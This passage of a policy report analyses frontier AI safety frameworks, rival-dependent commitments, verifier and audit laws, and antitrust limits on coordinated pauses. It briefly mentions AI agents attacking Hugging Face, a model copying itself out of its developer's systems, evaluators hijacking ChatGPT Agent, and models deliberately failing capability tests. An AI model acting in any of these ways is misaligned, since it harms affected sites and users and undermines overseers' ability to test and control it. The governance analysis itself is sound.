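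These scores measure what companies promised in their frameworks, not what they did, so a careless company that promised a lot could outscore a careful one with a short framework. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a report on the model's safety tests, although xAI's framework included a commitment to share evaluation results. The scores also depend on the choice of criteria. AI Lab Watch, another organisation's ranking, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

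Vague promises are harder to enforce. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, but a violation is hard to prove if the framework only requires the developer to "consider" a pause. Such a law could encourage developers to promise less.

#### How much the accord adds

The scores also help show how much the accord requires beyond what its signatories would have done anyway, a question Downs and colleagues asked about treaties. The accord's second layer requires an internal team to check a company's controls. On a similar criterion, internal audits, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia had scored zero, Google DeepMind and xAI 10%, and Anthropic 25%. The fourth layer concerns having a risk committee on the board, on which OpenAI had scored 90%, Anthropic 25%, and the other four signatories 10% or less.

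The accord asked most of its members for more than they had promised in their frameworks. Some may already have been doing what it asked without saying so, and Anthropic had since rewritten its framework. A company could also meet the terms by setting up a new committee that changes very little.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Several developers have written into their frameworks that the strength of their safeguards may depend on what other developers do.

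In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its own requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Google DeepMind changed its framework later the same year. According to Stelling and colleagues, the third version allows the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk compared with competitors' models. The second version had no such provision, and they found no clear explanation for the change.

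Meta's strictest rules apply only if a model "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario", a threshold that doesn't mention safeguards. The rules might therefore not cover a model that helps someone carry out an attack if a rival's model already provides the same help.

Anthropic has made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy already allowed an exception if a competitor went ahead without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". In February 2026, Anthropic removed the promise to pause unilaterally.

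#### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

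If competitors have such models, or soon will, Anthropic considers their safety measures. When it has strong evidence that all of them can make a strong safety argument, it promises to match or exceed their overall level of protection and to delay its own models until it does. Because the condition applies to every such competitor, it becomes harder to meet as their number grows.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own, if doing so would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. It doesn't promise to delay its models in the meantime.

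These commitments do not cover the situation of greatest concern in race models, in which a careless competitor is close behind. In that situation, Anthropic has neither a clear lead nor evidence that all its competitors are careful, so it has no duty to delay. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations, a statement it clarified in April 2026, but the decision remains with Anthropic.

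#### A sensible response or a race to the bottom

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective-action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. Firstpost quoted a company statement that also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

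This is consistent with Gan's model, in which one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Stelling and colleagues also note the Frontier Model Forum's argument that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic does want a common rule. Its policy recommends that third parties oversee all the relevant developers, and Amodei called in November for legislation that includes speed limits.

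But clauses like these can also permit a race to the bottom, because once one developer lowers its safeguards, the others can lower theirs without breaking a promise. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes Anthropic's earlier exception as a relaxation of its commitments, even though the paper otherwise favours open, conditional rules of this sort. Anthropic also changed its policy before the problem had occurred, writing that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

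Which reading is more convincing depends partly on the type of danger. An attacker who wants help making a weapon can choose the least protected model. If one developer already offers that help to anyone, strict safeguards on another's model prevent fewer attacks. This argument is much weaker for an AI that escapes its developer's control. One developer's unsafe AI doesn't make another's any safer, so each can add its own danger, as in one version of Gan's model.

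The effect of having more developers also depends on whether each one follows its weakest competitor or its strongest. Suppose the strength of each developer's safeguards is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. With two developers, the weakest safeguards average 33 and the strongest 67. With five, the averages are 17 and 83. Adding developers therefore makes it more dangerous to follow the weakest and more useful to follow the strongest.

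OpenAI's clause lets it weaken its safeguards if a competitor's are weaker, but they must stay stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic promises to match competitors' better safeguards, but this is one of the softer commitments in its policy. If companies use these clauses, they therefore seem more likely to lower standards than raise them as the number of developers grows.

#### Revisions without a stated reason

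Other changes to safety frameworks don't mention competitors. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, omitted them. xAI also replaced "would" with "may" in several promises and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

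Google DeepMind made its definition of dangerous progress in AI research less precise. It had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example, but later referred only to a substantial acceleration over historical rates.

Both companies may have had good reasons for these changes. Early thresholds were partly guesses, and a company can strengthen its precautions while simplifying its public document. But since neither company explained the changes clearly, outsiders can't tell whether each was correcting a mistake, reacting to rivals or avoiding an inconvenient limit. Anthropic published its reasoning, so people can at least dispute it.

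### Plans that rivals cannot see

A conditional promise works only if each developer can find out what the others will do. Mengesha argues that current frameworks make this difficult because they cover decisions inside one company. They set out what should happen when a model crosses a danger threshold, but competitors don't know how the company would weigh its options or what it would do in a crisis its framework doesn't cover. For instance, a model might copy itself out of a company's systems but be unable to improve itself. Developers would have to work out together, possibly for the first time, how serious this was.

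Mengesha compares the problem to experiments in which players have to contribute enough to prevent a climate disaster. Cooperation collapses when players don't know the threshold for disaster, even if they would all prefer to cooperate. AI developers also disagree about where the danger begins, and each may hold back less if it doubts that the others will hold back.

The proposed remedy is a registry run by a public authority. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for the same set of scenarios. Each would explain what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. The authority could then look for gaps and conflicts, and companies could lose a bond if they didn't follow their own plans.

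A system like this could make Anthropic's conditional promises easier to use by giving the company better evidence of its competitors' intentions. It would be much less useful if companies filed plans they didn't mean to carry out, a risk Mengesha acknowledges. Mengesha also expects companies to resist precise plans, because vague ones give them more freedom and bargaining power. The paper suggests starting with willing countries or companies instead of waiting for a global agreement.

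### An early test of Anthropic's commitments

In November 2026, Anthropic faced the kind of situation its new commitments were written for. On 10 November, it stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

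The verifier METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express. The uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8 times included the doubling in Anthropic's definition as well as rates well below it.

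Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically require Anthropic to delay anything. When Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model, its first commitment applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The policy doesn't specify how many months "soon" means. OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. That date could count as soon, or as far enough away to give Anthropic a comfortable lead.

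When competitors are close, the second commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that they are all careful. METR could question Anthropic's judgment of its own models because Anthropic gave METR access to them. To check Anthropic's judgment of its competitors, an overseer would need similar access to those companies.

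## Private verifiers and public authorities for frontier AI

METR could question Anthropic's judgment of its own models because Anthropic had chosen to give it access. In 2026, American lawmakers began to decide whether frontier developers must give verifiers access, who qualifies as a verifier, and what a developer gains from a good result. Illinois and California have passed laws, and members of Congress are considering a bill and a rival draft from Anthropic. Under all four, the developer appears to choose and pay its own verifier, as factories in Gujarat did before the trial there. The four differ mainly in their other measures to keep verifiers honest.

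### Two laws, a bill and a draft

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audits don't start until January 2028. The law covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

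California regulates AI auditors but does not require AI audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors in September 2026. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI for compliance with state law to register by January 2029, according to Mondaq. SB 813 lets auditors apply for a higher status, "independent verification organization", which the state will grant to those with proven expertise.

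Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July. The bill would require the largest developers to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending in committee.

Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill in October. The bill would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department but not to hold a licence, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the bill in November as an early, private draft.

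| | Illinois | California | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a check compulsory? | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No | Yes, with reports on the largest developers at least every six months | Yes, periodically |
| Who chooses and pays? | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Developer, apparently |
| Permission to operate | None needed | Registration, plus an optional state credential | Federal licence | Federal registration |
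| Who can remove a verifier? | Nobody | A state agency | Commerce Department | Unclear |
| Value of a good result | Meets a legal duty | May help in court | Meets a legal duty | Meets a legal duty |
| Status in early December 2026 | Signed | Signed, with criteria due by May 2027 | Pending, under revision | Private draft, under revision |

### Getting rid of a bad verifier

An Illinois auditor has to show that it is competent and has access to people who understand frontier models. James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, point out in The Korea Times that no board admits these auditors or can discipline them. They also doubt that anyone is ready to do the work. Accounting firms can check a company against its own rules but would have to learn about frontier models. Evaluation groups understand the models but don't usually certify compliance, and many have research ties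 to the developers, which might disqualify them. The Malackowskis would presumably benefit from a new auditing profession, but the shortage they describe is plausible. If only one or two auditors are ready by 2028, developers will have little chance to shop around, but it will also be hard to check one auditor's work against another's.

California's credential could help, because a developer could hire a verifier who holds it to do its Illinois audit. Each state would then supply something the other's law lacks. *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) requires California to set up procedures for suspending or removing verifiers, and the grounds it must consider include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity. AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work.

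The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the strongest safeguards of the four. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified were inadequately protected. Verifiers would have a reason to report problems in writing, because a verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

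The department could also order another assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings. It would never have to order one, though, whereas the rechecks in Gujarat were routine.

The bill would make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless somebody could prove wilful misconduct. Without immunity, firms might refuse the work, since a single claim could bankrupt them. But a careless verifier could lose its licence without having to pay for the harm. The bill therefore relies heavily on the department's willingness to revoke a licence, and revoking one would be difficult if only a few verifiers existed. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, expects licensed verifiers to compete and improve their methods. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many verifiers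 exist and how independent they are.

### What a good result is worth

An Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company has done what its safety framework promised. Stelling and colleagues found most frameworks weak, so a company could pass by keeping very modest promises. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the law, which suggests they didn't expect the audits to be very burdensome.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, notes that the bill treats compliance and adequacy separately. An auditor would check whether a developer had followed its framework, and a licensed verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough. This would make it harder for the largest developers to pass with a framework that commits them to little.

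Adequacy is much harder to judge. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon, and even more about how much good it will do. Models of credit rating suggest that shopping around is most worthwhile when honest raters disagree widely, so this standard could make a lenient verifier more valuable to a developer. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for assessments, which could narrow the disagreement.

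As California's lawmakers revised SB 813, they reduced the legal protection that developers would get from approval. An early version would have let developers use certification as a defence against liability in lawsuits over harm from their models. A later version would instead have had courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, unless the person suing showed otherwise. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

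Ball's plan for private governance relies on legal protection to attract developers because participation is voluntary. California has kept participation voluntary but removed most of that incentive. Developers are therefore less tempted to look for an easy verifier, but they also have less reason to hire any verifier at all. They may still want an audit to reassure customers or prepare for a lawsuit.

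A bad result also has to have consequences for the developer. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the Illinois attorney general can enforce that state's law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is at most 0.6% of a covered developer's annual revenue, while the EU can fine developers up to 3%.

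The Illinois attorney general might see only a redacted copy of an auditor's report. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final version, entitles state officials only to a copy from which the developer may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department and the US attorney general could see a licensed verifier's full report.

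### Who could stop a dangerous model

None of these texts lets a verifier block a release. Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the model without waiting for a court. The developer could then ask for a hearing and sue. The first suspension order would expire after 45 days, and longer ones would need a written finding.

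Anthropic's draft would require the department to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the aim was for an independent evaluator's assessment to back the request. Under that arrangement, the evaluator, the department and the judge would all have to agree before a model was suspended.

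Requiring all three bodies to agree makes releases safer but suspensions harder. Suppose each body, independently of the others, would want to suspend 80% of dangerous models and would wrongly want to suspend 10% of safe ones. If all three had to agree, they would suspend only 51% of dangerous models, but they would almost never suspend a safe one.

Which arrangement is better depends partly on whether one trusts the Secretary. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks Anthropic's draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency powers, but says a person who takes safety seriously might still limit those powers for fear that a president would use them against a company he disliked (thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic has an interest in limiting them, since the government made it suspend its most advanced models for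 nearly three weeks in June. Bullock prefers the draft in some other respects, because it has auditors work with a developer continuously and gives them better access to information.

### Developers and dates that the rules miss

A frontier developer with no revenue could avoid compulsory audits under both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, however dangerous its models. The Illinois law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act requires audits only of developers that have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over that period would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois. Baker Botts reports that the framework behind Anthropic's draft would cover developers that either earned more than $500 million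 a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would close the gap for developers without revenue.

Licensed verifiers would have even fewer clients. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. If five companies qualified and each hired one verifier, the market could support at most five verifiers, and probably fewer. It is therefore difficult to have many private verifiers when there are few developers, unless each developer has to hire more than one.

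Federal verification could also take a long time to start. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 July 2027, the Commerce Department would have until late December to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have a year to get a verifier, starting when the first verifier with room for a client is licensed. If that happened in March 2028, a developer might not need a verifier until March 2029. Developers will probably have released several generations of models by then.

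### How independent today's verifiers are

METR's investigation of OpenAI shows how much a verifier can depend on the company it is checking. METR was investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. The model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack.

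A verifier that expects to need another $400,000 in credits has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that provides them. This doesn't prove that METR softened its findings, and without the credits it might have had to do a smaller investigation or find another funder. Using a related model also carries a risk, because it may share the blind spots of the model under investigation. Paying for the credits from a public fund would remove the financial reason to please the company, but it wouldn't reduce the risk of shared blind spots.

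Some evaluators seem to worry about losing access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the auditor laws, said evaluators had told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Her account is second-hand, and she didn't name any finding that an evaluator had left out. But such omissions would be hard to document, because an evaluator would have to admit to them.

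More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards for independent evaluators. They want evaluators to control what they publish and to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. They also want developers to give several groups the same access as the developers' own safety staff. That addresses the problem of two verifiers with half the access each, since every group would see enough to reach its own judgment, but it would also give more outsiders the chance to leak a model.

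Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool the money that pays evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. She also wants evaluators to share their work so that others can judge it. A shared pool would make only half of the change tested in the Gujarat trial, because developers could still choose their evaluators. None of the four texts would have a public authority assign verifiers to developers.

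Views also differ on compulsory audits. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing models just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warns that companies often do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Both could be right, since a law might lead a company that would have avoided outside checks to do more, while a company that already welcomed them might start treating them as a formality.

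### Who is in charge in Europe

Public authorities don't depend on developers for business, but they still have to divide the work among themselves. The EU mainly separates oversight of models from oversight of the products built on them. Under the AI Act, only the European Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. National authorities oversee most products that use those models, such as a program that screens job applications. The AI Office can supervise both the model and the product when the same company makes them.

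A national authority may need information about a model to investigate a product. If the developer won't provide it, the authority can ask the AI Office to obtain it. This arrangement avoids having 27 countries test the same model and prevents developers from seeking out the most lenient country.

But if the AI Office is slow or timid about a model, national authorities can't take over and can only ask the Commission to act. A scientific panel can also alert the office to dangerous models, and Stan reports that the EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. The EU therefore has many people who can notice a problem with a model but only one body that can penalise its developer. Many governments also missed an August 2025 deadline to name their national authorities.

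### American states and the federal government

The United States has no federal law dividing responsibility for frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says they share a "core regulatory template", with similar definitions and thresholds. The Illinois law also stops the state's cities and counties from adding their own AI rules.

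Congress can override state laws, a power called pre-emption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

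The leading House bill has moved closer to the states' position. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) covered the June draft. The version introduced in July would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) named the laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of those this version targeted.

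On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would override only weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The earlier version would have capped what states could require of developers.

Neither version is close to becoming law. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a Republican president can veto their bills. Anthropic plans to revise the pre-emption language in its draft. Cimino said the revision would make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

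### What national institutes gain by testing together

Britain, the United States and several other countries have public institutes that test AI models. In 2024, the British and American institutes both tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They ran separate but complementary tests, so one institute might have found a weakness that the other missed.

The best example of a useful second finding came in September 2025, when OpenAI reported that the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that could use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's engineers first thought the flaws were harmless because of the system's other protections, but the testers combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The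 British institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI had already tested its own products, so these were gains from outside checking. The two institutes looked at different dangers, which probably helped more than repeating the same test would have.

Institutes have also tested the same model to compare their methods. In the first exercise by an international network of institutes, in 2024, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore examined Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. Two overseers may therefore disagree because they set up the test differently rather than because of anything they noticed about the model. They need to share the details of their methods before a second result can confirm or correct the first.

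Few countries could contribute much to evaluating and verifying frontier AI yet. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most did relatively well on institutions and worse on evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The review relies on public information, so it could miss confidential work. It recommends coordinated evaluations that produce comparable results.

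Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry. O'Shaughnessy thinks an international system will be very hard to create until the United States has a domestic one.

### One rulebook or several

Companies object that several authorities will impose different duties. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, says states might define AI products differently. His example was online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data needed to do so. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers also fears smaller businesses will withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult.

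These complaints are reasonable for AI law in general but much weaker for frontier oversight. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by CCIA's count. Only a handful deal with frontier safety, and the Illinois audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CCIA also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate is almost no help in judging what frontier developers spend on complying with several states' rules.

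The laws also include ways to avoid duplicated work. A developer can meet Illinois's requirements by complying with a federal law that the state accepts as equivalent. California's agency must let auditors reuse earlier work that meets the state's requirements. Authorities can coordinate across borders too. In August, California aligned the timing of its watermarking rules for AI-generated content with the EU's.

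Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, defends state laws as experiments that Congress can learn from. This argument is fairly strong for AI because nobody knows yet which audits work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Illinois and California are trying different approaches, so other governments can see whether compulsory audits are useful without licences, and whether anyone volunteers for an audit when approval brings so little benefit. But if all states copied the same template, they would learn less, and a mistake in it would affect all of them.

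Having several authorities can also preserve some oversight if one retreats. Colorado replaced its broad AI law in May 2026 after xAI and the Justice Department sued, before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado's retreat didn't change other states' laws. If a single national rule had replaced all state laws, a similar retreat would have affected the whole country.

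Suppose there is an 80% chance that a federal authority will enforce its rules seriously, and a 50% chance that each of three states will. If these chances are independent, there is a 97.5% chance that at least one of the four will do so. But they may not be independent, because the same federal lawsuits and threats to cut broadband funding could make all three states back down.

A single set of federal rules can have more than one enforcer. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules. If the US attorney general sued over a violation, states couldn't bring new cases over the same violation while the federal case was open, and any state case already filed would have to wait. This would stop two governments from pursuing the same violation at once, but it could also let a reluctant federal government delay a more determined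 state.

If Congress left Illinois's law in place, the state could provide a second means of enforcement. A developer that chose to comply through an equivalent federal law would also violate Illinois law if it broke the federal rule. The state attorney general could then enforce the federal standard even if the federal government had stopped doing so.

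## Designs for oversight of many developers by many bodies

Adding a second enforcer doesn't help if the rule doesn't cover the developer. The White House accord covers only companies that sign it, and Illinois's audit law covers only companies that earn enough. A rule triggered by capability would instead cover any developer whose model could do something dangerous.

### A common rule triggered by capability

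Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed a scheme of this kind. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines it from a lawyer's point of view. Testers check every frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models, while investigators study the capability and put safeguards in place. Work resumes once the developers reach set safety thresholds.

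The scheme removes one reason for developers to hide a bad result. A developer that stops alone gives up its lead, but under the scheme its rivals have to stop too. Developers can also work at full speed until a model fails, whereas Gan's model limits their speed permanently.

The drawback is that one failed test can halt several companies. If five developers each submit two models a year, and the tests wrongly fail one safe model in 20, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm a year. A second team should therefore repeat a failed test before the other four developers stop. Those four would still have a strong incentive to argue that their models weren't similar to the one that failed.

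The trigger is hard to define. Training computation is fairly easy to measure, but it misses small, capable models such as o1-mini. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from bank regulation, which requires banks with riskier assets to hold more capital. It scores a model by multiplying its effective training computation by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for how many users and other systems it can affect. Models with higher scores face more audits, tighter restrictions on their tools and slower deployment.

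For example, a model trained with 100 units of computation scores 4 if its autonomy is 0.8 and its reach is 0.05, but 20 if its autonomy is 0.4 and its reach is 0.5. A fully isolated model would score zero however capable it was, so Mehta sets a minimum reach for models above a capability threshold.

Another flaw, which would be harder to fix, is that Mehta measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. A model's score can therefore fall just because a rival has built a more dangerous one. This makes the scores more useful for deciding which models need the most attention than for deciding which are safe.

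Mehta's proposal covers models that developers use internally, which a rule about releases would miss. It would start as a voluntary pilot because the American agencies that might run it can't yet demand the reports it needs. Any trigger based on a model's capabilities also depends on tests that models can't recognise and deliberately fail. A national law can't easily reach a developer that does no business in the country.

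### A strict core group that others join later

Without a law, a few leading developers could accept strict terms first and admit others later. The group would start small because of the finding that a demanding agreement may hold only a few members, and would then try to grow. New members could be held to the same audits and release rules as the founders, perhaps with a year to comply.

Newcomers need a reason to join the group. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. A developer outside the group would then lose government business, but this would do little to attract a company that sells mainly to consumers or foreign customers.

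Some historical evidence supports starting small. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) examines fifty older methods of control, from football referees to trading halts on stock exchanges. Almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Banking supervision, for instance, started by agreement and became law later. But methods that failed after one party tried them are less likely to appear on such a list, so it can't show how often a small start succeeds.

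A core group could also write its conditions to keep competitors out. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the developer Cohere, objected in September 2026 to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. To prevent this, a public authority should set the conditions and decide who meets them. The group would need a minimum-participation clause only if its founders were unwilling to start alone.

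### What competition law allows

Developers that agree with each other to hold back may be breaking US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition (the "rule of reason"), but they treat some agreements, including most deals between rivals to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification.

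Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would survive a legal challenge, including joint testing and the exchange of incident reports. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. A joint pause is riskier because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell something. How risky depends on its form:

- If each developer pauses on its own under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge.
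- If developers sign a contract to pause together, a court could find it illegal per se.
- If each developer signs separately with the same auditor, which tells them all when to stop, they have a better defence. But one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.
- If a law orders developers to pause, they can obey it without breaking competition law.

The central difficulty in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) is that the commitments, verification and penalties for cheating that make a pause work also prove that the companies had an agreement. A court might not accept safety as an excuse. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

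Companies have reason to worry about lawsuits. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies, claiming that an illegal agreement would make their subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The suit may fail, since publicly endorsing the same idea isn't necessarily an agreement, but even a weak case takes time and money to defend against.

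A safe harbour is a legal promise that conduct within set limits won't bring liability or enforcement. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes existing ones as only partial protection. The main options, most of which Felstead discusses, differ a lot in what they cover:

| Option | What it offers | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law on research joint ventures | Courts use the rule of reason, and damages can be limited to the actual loss instead of triple | Pauses, because the law excludes limits on output |
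| An exemption like the one for cybersecurity | Developers can share information and help each other with model risks | Probably any joint slowdown |
| New guidelines from the competition agencies | Developers know how the agencies would judge a plan | Lawsuits by customers and states |
| A business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it currently intends to sue over a specific plan | Lawsuits by others, and a change of mind |
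| A law requiring pauses | Developers are obeying an order | Very little, but Congress has to pass it |

The Justice Department restarted its business review letters in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). Felstead also suggests amending the joint-venture law to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

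*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Amodei published a narrower request for a waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver.

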